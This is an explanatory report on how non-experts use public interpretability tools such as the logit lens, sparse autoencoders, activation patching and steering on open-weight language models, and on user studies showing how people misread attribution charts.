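# What happens when non-experts use public interpretability tools on open-weight models

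## The tools, what they display, and who uses them

An open-weight language model, such as Meta's Llama, Google DeepMind's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download. Someone with a large enough computer can run the model, stop it partway through a calculation, and look at the numbers inside and change them. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from those numbers. For years this work required programming skill and a research background. Since 2023, a few websites and free software packages have let users perform the same operations with buttons and text boxes, and people with no training in the field now use these tools and publish what they find.

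How well these people understand what they see is mostly unknown. Researchers have measured how often lay readers misjudge older kinds of explanation, such as highlighted words, but no published study appears to measure error rates for the tools now in wide use. The evidence on those tools consists of individual documented episodes and inferences from the tools' known faults. To judge any of this evidence, readers need some idea of what the tools do, starting with how a chatbot produces a word.

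### From a prompt to the next word

The model behind a chatbot produces a reply one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool for beginners, mentions that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum".

Each token becomes a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and gives every token in the prompt a vector of 1,600 numbers. The vector then passes through 48 layers. In each layer a component called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a second component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes the result. The layer adds its output to the vector it received:

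$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position as it enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what the layer computes. The vector at a given layer and position is called an *activation*, and the running total at one position, from the first layer to the last, is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, which means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by an output matrix, $W_U$. This turns the vector's 1,600 numbers into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function converts the scores to probabilities, the software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the calculation runs again.

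The model predicts the next word at every position in the prompt, even where the user has already supplied it. Displays of the model's internals therefore contain many predictions about text that is already in the prompt, which surprises people who have only used chatbots.

A prompt of 20 tokens produces 20 × 48 = 960 activations in GPT-2, or about one and a half million numbers, none of them labeled. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) point out in *NNsight and NDIF* that the usual paid interfaces give no access to intermediate activations. With open weights, the numbers are in the memory of whichever machine runs the model, and a few lines of code can copy or overwrite them. The drawback is that outsiders study Llama, Gemma or Qwen, and what they find may not hold for the assistant they use every day.

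### Tools that observe

The simplest tool takes the last step of the calculation and applies it early. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, fed vectors from the middle of GPT-2 to the output matrix and got sensible words back. The post *interpreting GPT* named this trick the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

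$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

where LayerNorm is the normalising step. In one of nostalgebraist's examples GPT-2 has to continue "We train GPT-3, an aut". An early guess is "oreceptor", and later layers settle on the correct "oregressive".

A column of guesses like that is easy to take for a train of thought. The algebra shows what is missing from it. From layer $\ell$ onwards, the model's real output is

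$$\text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]W_U$$

and the lens sets the whole sum to zero. It gives the answer the model would produce if every remaining layer contributed nothing, and nobody trained the remaining layers to contribute nothing. For GPT-2 the approximation works reasonably well. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model of similar design, Belrose and colleagues compared how often the lens and the final layer favour each word on average, and found the two 4 to 5 bits apart at most layers. For scale, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer and applies it before the output matrix. PatchLens uses the plain lens all the same, because someone has to fit the correction separately for every model on offer, so its users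 see the cruder version.

Even a well-fitted lens gives only a partial view of the model. A later layer may overwrite the top word at layer 10, and information the model depends on may never appear as a top word. The original post included the caveat that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

The logit lens can describe an activation only in terms of possible next tokens. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes it in terms of a vocabulary learned from the activations themselves. The motive is superposition: models seem to represent more concepts than a vector has entries, so the concepts overlap and a single entry rarely stands for one thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states the working assumption as an equation, $x = \sum_j a_j g_j$, in which an activation $x$ is a sum of unknown directions $g_j$ and nearly all the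 weights $a_j$ are zero. The SAE is a small second network that tries to recover the directions. In the usual form, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, it first computes

$$c = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc})$$

The list $c$ is much longer than $x$, and ReLU turns every negative entry into zero. A second matrix rebuilds $x$ from $c$. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt $x$ and a large total in $c$, so only a few entries stay above zero for any piece of text. Each entry is a *feature*, and the direction it adds to the rebuilt $x$ is the feature's direction.

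One such feature has a public page on Neuronpedia, the largest of the websites discussed here. It is number 130263 in a dictionary of about 131,000 features, trained on layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It has two labels, each a language model's summary of example texts. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled it "lens". OpenAI's o4-mini described it as responding to technical terms for camera equipment, most strongly to "lens" and nearly as strongly to words like "aperture" and "focal".

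When this feature is active, the activation has a component along a direction that tends to go with text about cameras. Saying that the model "has a concept of lenses" is a stronger claim, and it depends on choices made in training the SAE. One is the length of the dictionary, which in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features* is $R$ times the length of the activation, where the researcher picks $R$. Another is the penalty, which pushes towards a short list of active features whether or not the model works that way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), on features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, points to several projects on whether SAEs learn blends of several features or fail to learn ones that researchers expected to find.

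### Tools that intervene

A lens or an SAE leaves open whether the model makes any use of what the tool picked out. To test that, someone has to change the state and run the model again. The standard method, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another. In PatchLens the user does it with a mouse, and Lincroft and colleagues give this example on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and keep the activations.
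2. Run "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model predicts "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the layer-20 activation at the last fragment of "Colosseum" with the layer-20 activation from "Tower". The model now predicts "Paris".

In the copied cell, the logit lens had ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Someone using only the lens would have had weak evidence that this activation could determine which city the model named. The patch showed that the activation was enough to change the answer for this pair of prompts, but not whether the same information is also present elsewhere or whether this layer matters for other landmarks.

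The choice of prompts determines what activation patching can reveal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares "The Colosseum is in" with two other prompts. Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" isolates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, and comparing it with an Italian version of the sentence isolates the parts that deal with language. Patching doesn't reveal anything the model does identically for both prompts in a pair.

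The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a component C works only when both A and B do. Repairing A alone in a broken run has no effect because B is still broken, but damaging A alone in a working run spoils the answer. If C needs only one of the two, repairing A alone restores the answer, and damaging A alone has no effect because B still works. Real models contain arrangements of this second kind. When researchers disable certain attention heads (the separate units that make up attention), backup heads compensate, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite they recovered about 70% of what was lost, so a small change after removing a component is poor evidence that it was idle.

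Patching one place at a time has another blind spot, which Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out exactly for simple cases. Let component A feed component B, summarise their outputs as two numbers $a$ and $b$, and suppose that B normally lands at $b = ma + c$. Patching A moves the pair along that line. Patching B leaves $a$ at its usual value, $a_0$. Now take any theory of how the two produce the answer and add a multiple of

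$$g = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

The first bracket is zero when someone patches only B, and the second is zero when someone patches only A. So the old and new theories give the same predictions for every one-at-a-time experiment, but their predictions can differ when both components change together. With two components, a theory in the form of a cubic polynomial has 10 coefficients, and one-at-a-time patching supplies 7 independent constraints, leaving 30.0% of the coefficients undetermined. With five components, it supplies 16 constraints for 56 coefficients, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

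Real models don't follow this algebra exactly. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues found that patching one place at a time always picked up some of the predicted interaction, but only weakly. In 171 of those runs, the interaction showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when they patched both places at once. They also tested whether one attention head's effect in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit stays the same when the head that feeds it is changed. The effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The assumption that effects carry over can therefore be a good one, but testing it required a joint experiment, which PatchLens rules out by deliberately limiting patching to one place at a time.

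Results also depend on technique. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the prompt can lead to different conclusions. An example audit in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) has ten steps and includes repeating the work with other metrics, random seeds and sets of prompts, none of which a user does with a single drag of the mouse.

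Steering also writes to the model's state, but with a direction that the user chooses. The software replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is its strength, which is negative to suppress the direction. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, setting three neurons (single entries inside an MLP) in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 makes the model continue the prompt "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". Each neuron writes along its own fixed direction into the residual stream, so raising all three amounts to adding one combined direction. Public tools let people steer with words. *I built a web tool*, a July 2026 post on the forum Hacker News, describes inserting "fire" into a middle layer during a prompt about the ocean, after which the answer drifted towards heat.

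Successful steering shows that a direction can change the model's output, but it gives little evidence about whether the model was using that direction before the intervention. A large enough steering strength $\alpha$ also moves the activation outside the range that occurs in ordinary text, where almost any direction might change the answer. The natural control is to steer with a random direction of the same length, which a user who only moves a slider until something happens has not done.

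### How access widened

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work for the general public on the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that an early experiment in collecting explanations from volunteers grew into a game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players saw the texts on which a neuron responded most strongly, then voted for an explanation or wrote their own. They submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. This is encouraging evidence that untrained people can do this kind of work, although language models did the scoring, and recognizing what activates a neuron is easier than working out what the neuron is for.

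Lin closed the game in early 2024 because he had concluded that it addressed only a small part of one research question, and he rebuilt the site for researchers. A programming interface for interpretability and steering followed in March. On 31 March 2025 he released the site's code and more than four terabytes of data, covering 11 models, over 60 million features and over 50 million explanations. The announcement's subtitle was "Interpretability tools for absolutely everyone, for free", so the site was again intended for the public, now with research tools instead of a game.

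Large models posed a separate obstacle because people could download them without being able to run them. Just loading a 530-billion-parameter model takes about a terabyte of graphics-card memory, spread over many devices. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 still studied weak models, defined as scoring below 40% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam. Their solution was to keep large models running on shared machines and let researchers run experiments on them remotely. Northeastern University (2024) announced on 2 May 2024 that it would lead this effort, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF said academia did not then have this ability to look inside leading models.

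NDIF's service is free, and the largest language model in its catalogue is Llama-3.1-405B. The terms in NDIF's *The Fabric* limit use of the publicly funded computers to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator, but anyone with their own hardware can run the underlying software, NNsight. At first, both required users to write Python. On 10 October 2025, NDIF opened a public beta of Workbench, a website for exploring a 405-billion-parameter model without code.

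By late 2026 Neuronpedia's front page listed about forty models, from GPT-2 small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and more than five terabytes of data. Posts on the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, give the dates of the additions that drew the widest public. Attribution graphs, diagrams of estimated influences between features, arrived in June 2025. Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in prose, followed in May 2026, and the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, in July. In August the site moved to a faster engine, which Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, credits with allowing larger models and higher usage limits. On 9 November 2026 the site returned to neurons, its first subject, and published 8.6 million of them for nine models, with 1.3 million community explanations.

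### Who the non-experts are

"Non-expert" here means anyone without research training in interpretability, a group with little else in common. A *novice* has no technical background in AI, like the 61 people whom Lincroft and colleagues recruited online to evaluate PatchLens. A *practitioner* builds or uses machine learning for a living but does not study the insides of models, and may know what a vector is but not what conclusions a patching result supports. An *independent researcher* is a technically able person working outside the laboratory that produced the method or result. The label "non-expert" fits this last group badly, because some of its members know the mathematics as well as anyone in a laboratory but lack either colleagues to check their work or access to the proprietary model behind the original finding. The logit lens, for example, came from a blogger outside OpenAI who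 was studying OpenAI's model.

Users can also go wrong in two ways. One is a *misreading*, a conclusion that the method behind a display does not support. For example, a novice might run the plain logit lens on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and see the word she has just typed at the top of layer after layer. She might decide that the model is about to repeat it, but the display would be the same whatever the model wrote next. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens often returns the input word in more than half of BLOOM's layers, and they count this among the lens's failures.

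An *overclaim* is a published or widely repeated statement that is stronger than the evidence behind it. Natural language autoencoders come with a score for how closely a second network can rebuild the activation from the prose description. The newsletter writer agairola, in *First credible LLM explainability mechanism in 3 years*, tells readers that above 0.85 "you can mostly trust it". This is an overclaim because a high score shows that the description as a whole carried information the second network could use, but the network can rebuild the activation well even when some sentences in the description are false.

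Anyone can compare a published overclaim with the evidence, but a misreading usually leaves no record. To count misreadings, an experimenter has to show people a display and ask them questions whose answers the experimenter already knows.

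## Experiments on how people read highlighted words and importance scores

Researchers have run experiments of this kind for years, but on an older type of display. *Input attribution* scores each part of a model's input, such as a word, a pixel or an entry on a loan application, by how much it contributed to the output. The software shows the scores as coloured highlighting or a bar chart. Most of the models studied were classifiers, which sort photographs into categories, for example, or loan applicants into approved and refused.

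### What a highlight measures

Imagine a toy model that rates restaurant reviews and responds to only two words. Let $n$ be 1 if the review contains "not" and 0 otherwise, let $b$ do the same for "bad", and let the model's score be

$$S = -n - 2b + 4nb$$

where a positive score means a favourable review. "The food was bad" scores −2. "The food was not bad" scores −1 − 2 + 4 = 1, so the model counts it as favourable.

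The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay put. For "not" it is $4b - 1 = 3$, and for "bad" it is $4n - 2 = 2$. Many tools multiply the gradient by the input, which makes no difference here because both inputs equal 1. A popular refinement, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $z$ that stands for an empty sentence and averages the gradient along a straight line to the real input $x$. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the general formula, under which word $i$ gets the score

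$$A_i = (x_i - z_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{z + t(x - z)}\, dt$$

In the toy model, the gradients at a fraction $t$ of the way along the line are $4t - 1$ for "not" and $4t - 2$ for "bad". Their averages are 1 and 0.

| | The | food | was | not | bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in score without the word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

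One tool would therefore shade both words and another would shade only "not", and both would be correct. Deleting "bad" takes the score from 1 to −1 and turns a favourable verdict into an unfavourable one, but a reader who sees the word left white will probably conclude that the model ignored it. Its importance comes out as zero because "bad" lowers the score by 2 on its own and raises it by 2 when "not" is present, and these effects cancel. Shapley values, the basis of the widely used SHAP software, average a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added to the sentence, and they are also 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad".

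None of these scores shows what "bad" would do in a different review. Gradients and deletion also match here because the toy model's score is a linear function of each word taken separately, which isn't true of real models.

### Highlighting that barely depended on the model

Adebayo and colleagues tested how much some popular highlighting displays depend on the model. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers, including a large network called Inception v3, with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input. After each step they recomputed the highlighting. If the highlighting stays the same even when all the weights are random, it can't depend on anything the network learned.

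Plain gradients changed when the network was randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture for the random network as for the trained one. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its scores became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, but in a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible several steps later because the formula multiplies by the input. Anyone judging by eye could have approved highlighting from a randomized network. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, produces similar pictures.

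Later work narrowed this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods on images and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded when the model's weights were randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the task. Even guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. So failing the 2018 tests doesn't rule a method out for every use, but a person can't tell from one highlighted picture whether the method would pass.

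### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 people who build models for a living at a large technology company. Each got a notebook with US census data from 1994, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, a printed tutorial and one of two tools. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model. The additive model's prediction is a sum of one curve per variable, so its charts show the model itself.

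The exercise contained six problems that data scientists had described in earlier interviews. For one of them, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made the model's predictions spike at 38. The researchers counted a problem as caught if a participant showed any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants still caught only 2.5 of the six on average, and they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Four of the 11 caught the problem with age. One who didn't said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another was reassured that SHAP was "a publicly available tool... must be doing something right". Ten participants noticed that a model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present, but one of the questions nearly stated this.

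The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw doctored charts, in which the variable names had been rearranged so that the least influential appeared the most important. These respondents rightly had less confidence in the model. But the two groups did not differ detectably in how they rated its readiness for deployment, and few people in either group voiced suspicion.

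Respondents also had to say what the score axis on each chart represented. For charts explaining a single prediction, 5.6% described it accurately, 16.4% gave a partly accurate description and 23.4% just repeated the axis title. The other 54.6% were wrong, often because they mistook the scores for the model's predictions. For charts summarising the whole model, 1.9% of respondents described the axis accurately.

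These are error rates, but harsh ones, since someone who copies an axis title into a text box may understand more than they wrote. In the survey, participants' confidence rose with their accuracy at reading the charts (a correlation of 0.49), and people with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. Accuracy also varied by tool and was lower among SHAP users. Kaur and colleagues could not measure whether the tools did harm, because nobody worked without one.

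### Lay readers and the length of words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) studied how people perceive highlighted words in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. Fifty workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each saw 150 sentences from reviews, with the words shaded in red. For the sentence "Great Service, Thanks Don," for example, they rated from 1 to 7 how important the word "Don" had been to the model.

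The researchers used no model and drew the shades at random, separately for each participant. The shades therefore had no systematic connection to a word's length or meaning, so any effect of either on the ratings had to come from how people read the display.

The 7,500 ratings depended mostly on the shade, so people were broadly reading the display as intended. But they also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell, probably in part because a longer word has a larger coloured box. Words in long sentences got lower ratings. Emotionally strong words got higher ones, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what should matter. One participant gave a full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Ratings also rose gradually during the session.

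Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 new participants and real integrated-gradients scores from a sentiment model. Apart from the shading itself, only word length had an effect in all three studies. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) later found that the surrounding words also have an effect.

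The third study also tested two altered displays. One replaced the shading with bars, which give every word the same drawing area regardless of its length, and this removed the effect of word length. The other kept the colours, but the researchers used the first study's data to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and made the shades lighter or darker to compensate. This removed the upward drift during the session but introduced a new word-length distortion as bad as the old one. Most other effects persisted with both displays. For example, people still judged a word by its rank within the sentence, although the researchers had expected the bars to prevent this.

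All of these results are shifts in ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. No shade of red has a correct rating, so the study can't show what share of readers were wrong. If readers rate a long word higher than a short one in the same shade, length has affected their reading, but they may not have drawn any false conclusion from it.

### User studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) set out to count the false conclusions people draw from explanations of a model's decisions. They showed 316 people, most with little knowledge of AI, charts of how a model had scored applicants for a higher credit-card limit. Each person then answered ten questions. The chart contained the answers to four, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

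With a SHAP bar chart, people correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that the chart could answer. When the chart couldn't answer a question, they chose "cannot tell" only 28.7% of the time and gave an unsupported answer the rest of the time. A typical question asked whether the predicted score would go up if one of the applicant's figures increased. In interviews before the experiment, one participant saw three negative bars and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". This reasoning fails because an importance score describes the present input and doesn't predict what would happen with a different one, as the word "bad" in the toy model shows.

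Another group saw curves showing how the prediction changes as one variable changes, and did even worse. The interviews showed that people had assumed the variable with the steepest curve was the most important.

Some participants practised with a chatbot before the test. One version explained when a question went beyond the chart, and a fuller version also supplied a second chart that could answer it. Nobody had the chatbot during the test itself. The share of unanswerable questions that people recognised was as follows:

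| Display | Chart only | Chatbot explained limits | Chatbot also supplied another chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance bars | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Prediction curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Hearing many times that a chart can't answer their question may have led people to tick "cannot tell" more often, but that can't be the whole explanation, because with the importance bars their accuracy on answerable questions also rose, to about 80%. Extra practice may have contributed, since the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others 10. Adding more charts alone did not reliably help. Some interviewees who saw three kinds of chart side by side took apparent agreement between two of them as proof that their misreading was right.

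Charts can also improve judgement. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran studies with 818 non-experts on charts from five explanation tools, some of them for biased loan models. Charts that gave explicit attribution values helped people understand the model and detect bias, and the better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it. But designers can also use charts to mislead. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations, and changing only the chart so that people noticed less bias raised it by 0.19.

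This fits with what Xuan and colleagues found. Kaufman and colleagues asked comprehension questions about what the charts displayed, such as which factor weighed most in the decision, and people are fairly good at answering those.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether less accurate highlighting makes an AI harder to predict. They showed 200 graduates wavy lines, each with a highlighted stretch, and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would label each line A or B. The label depended on a peak or valley hidden in the line. The highlighting covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, the groups predicted 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of labels correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The gap between the top two groups could be due to chance. In the bottom two groups,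 nobody predicted more than 75% of labels correctly, but 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

Perfect highlighting did not guarantee understanding either. Of the 51 people who saw it, 23 predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, but nine of those 23 described the wrong rule when asked what rule the AI used. Every participant saw some highlighting, so the study did not test whether poor highlighting is worse than none.

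Newer evidence on practitioners is slightly more favorable than that of Kaur and colleagues, though it concerns how well they produce explanations rather than how well they interpret them. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers designed explanations for end users, and 7% of the explanations for individual predictions and 12% of those for whole models were inscrutable or technically wrong. One consisted of raw SHAP values for only the top row of pixels in an image. Jargon was a more common fault.

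### Why the numbers don't transfer to feature explorers

With importance bars, participants in Xuan and colleagues' study were wrong 32.4% of the time on questions about what the chart showed and 71.3% of the time on questions about what it didn't, so the overall error rate depends on the mix of questions. People who open a feature explorer such as Neuronpedia choose their own questions, and nobody knows what mix they choose. They may often ask about things the display doesn't show. When participants could ask the chatbot whatever they liked, 77.5% of their queries went beyond the chart, according to a language model that sorted the queries.

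Drawing the scores as bars removed the effect of word length, so shifts in ratings depend on how the scores are displayed. Feature explorers also shade words in example texts, so word length could affect how people read those too. But the shading in feature explorers shows how active a feature is at a word, not how much the word contributed to an answer.

Another difference is that an importance score is attached to something the reader already knows, such as the word "bad" or an applicant's number of loans. A feature comes with a description that another model wrote, so a reader can be wrong about what the feature is before even considering its importance. Fluent descriptions may also be persuasive. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study on fake reviews, participants found explanations in sentences more convincing than highlighted words, and one praised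 a "rational and in-depth explanation for the decision made". Such approval is weak evidence of understanding, because Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of an explanation tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was entirely correct.

Some explorers, however, let users steer a feature and watch the output change. That would expose some wrong forecasts that the credit-card participants couldn't test, so the error rate could be lower as well as higher. Lincroft and colleagues reviewed the literature before their own experiment with PatchLens and found that almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability output came from methods that don't examine the model's internal computation.

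## Novices running experiments on a 70-billion-parameter model

PatchLens is one of the few interpretability tools that researchers have tested on people with no technical background. It runs in a browser and offers the logit lens and activation patching on large open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Lincroft and colleagues ran three studies: a workshop before they designed the tool, a pilot, and a randomised comparison with another teaching tool. The studies show what novices try to do with PatchLens and where they get stuck, but Lincroft and colleagues did not count how often people misread the display.

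### What one patch shows

PatchLens displays a prompt as a grid. Each row is a token, each column is a layer, and each cell shows the word that the logit lens ranks first at that point, with darker shading for a higher probability. Clicking a cell lists the ten highest-ranked words and highlights the part of the grid that could have influenced that cell. The highlighted part covers only earlier tokens and layers because the model never passes information backwards.

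To patch, the user loads two prompts and drags a cell from one grid onto the same layer of the other. A third grid shows the patched run, with one colour for cells the patch couldn't affect and another for later cells whose values changed. In the Eiffel Tower example, copying just the layer-20 cell at "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt changed "Rome" to "Paris".

The residual stream at layer 20 contains everything the earlier layers added, and the patch carries all of it across, so the model may have worked out which city the tower is in before layer 20. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's output in a corrupted run brings "Prize" back, even though the neuron needs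 the head to produce that output.

The user reads only a few words in the cell, but the drag moves the whole vector, so the experiment also doesn't show that those words caused the change. Lincroft and colleagues come close to claiming that they did, and go beyond the evidence, when they write that the patch establishes that the words the learner read there were information the output depended on. The lens shows only how the vector scores against possible next tokens. The top word in the cell was "France", yet the answer became "Paris". The vector might have carried the city, the identity of the tower, or both. Separating these would mean moving only part of the vector, which PatchLens doesn't allow.

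Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using a different example. Suppose an experimenter edits an activation and the model starts refusing requests. This shows that the edit changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will work against new prompts designed to get round refusals.

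### Thirteen philosophers and a notebook

Thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research took part in the workshop at an AI summer school. They worked through a programming notebook on the logit lens, running the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on NDIF's shared machines. They then explored their own questions. Ten finished, and nine of them found signs of interesting behaviour.

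To test whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers, one student wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several layers, but the model's final output was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

This is a good find but hard to interpret. The lens shows single tokens, so "steward" could be the first part of "stewardess", which would fit the stereotype. It could also appear because pilots and stewards are mentioned in the same texts. To tell these explanations apart, the student would have to reverse the pairs so that the pattern required a male counterpart, try other occupations, and count how often the stereotyped word appeared. The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model's general behaviour.

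Other students struggled with the experiments themselves. One who was studying rhyme had to revise a prompt before the model gave a rhyming word, because it kept predicting a more common word that didn't rhyme. Another generated so many variants that they couldn't look at all the graphs. Ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the coloured grids that researchers use to show logit-lens results. Explaining why the model predicts a word at every position in the prompt also took up much of the session.

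Several students said they trusted the logit lens because of their conversations with the facilitators, not because of its output. Some students, who had been the most confident at the start, left less confident that they could explain how a model produces text. That drop may be a healthy correction, since the same students were making competent observations.

### From one prompt to a general claim

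Specialists have the same problem with single prompts, but they have procedures for dealing with it. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which changes one component at a time to generate ideas, from confirmatory patching, which tests a proposed circuit (a set of components thought to produce a behaviour). To test a circuit, researchers corrupt everything outside it, across a wide range of prompts, and check whether the behaviour survives. PatchLens supports only exploratory patching.

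Even a large set of prompts can mislead if they all have the same form. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small matches its verb to a singular or plural subject. For each sentence they identified a circuit, the set of connections inside the model that mattered most. The sentences fell into two groups according to their wording, and circuits overlapped heavily within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. They found similar dependence on wording in two other tasks, and argue that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers every way of phrasing a task.

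Different circuits may still do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits extracted from different groups of inputs for one task and found that they differed in structure but not in function. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether circuits found on one variant of a task worked on another, using 32 variants of four tasks and 600 prompts to find each circuit. They often failed, and their structure was a poor guide to which ones would. The median overlap between two circuits' strongest connections, where 1 means identical, was 0.45 when neither worked on the other's variant and 0.54 when both did.

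Some findings do carry over to new prompts. Kadu and colleagues repeated their test of whether one attention head's effect stays the same when an earlier head changes, using 24 new prompts built from eight templates. The result met their preset criteria in all eight templates, but they had to run the prompts to find out. If a PatchLens user rewords the Colosseum sentence, the patch may still work, work only in another cell, or fail, and the user can't tell which from the original grid.

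People also reason from single cases outside interpretability. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of the researcher Qian Yang, describes a study in which ten people, seven of them programmers of some kind, designed prompts for a GPT chatbot. They explored "opportunistically" but struggled to make systematic progress.

### The design and the pilot

The workshop, together with earlier research on teaching tools, led Lincroft and colleagues to five design challenges, each with a matching goal:

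| Challenge | What PatchLens does about it |
|---|---|
| Activations have no readable form, and research plots assume training | Shows them as words, arranged by layer and position |
| An intervention is only one part of an experiment | Guided activities supply a question and an interpretation before the user runs anything |
| An informative result can look like a malfunction | The activities use prompts that their authors have checked in advance |
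| A result doesn't display its own limits | Explanations beside each view cover what the method can't show |
| The model differs from the assistants people know | Runs large models, and explains the difference on opening slides |

The third challenge, which is easy to underestimate, is interpreting a patch that doesn't change the answer. If a user patches a cell and the answer stays "Rome", this suggests to a researcher that the relevant information is somewhere else. A novice can't tell whether that is the reason, or whether the prompts were badly chosen or the tool is broken.

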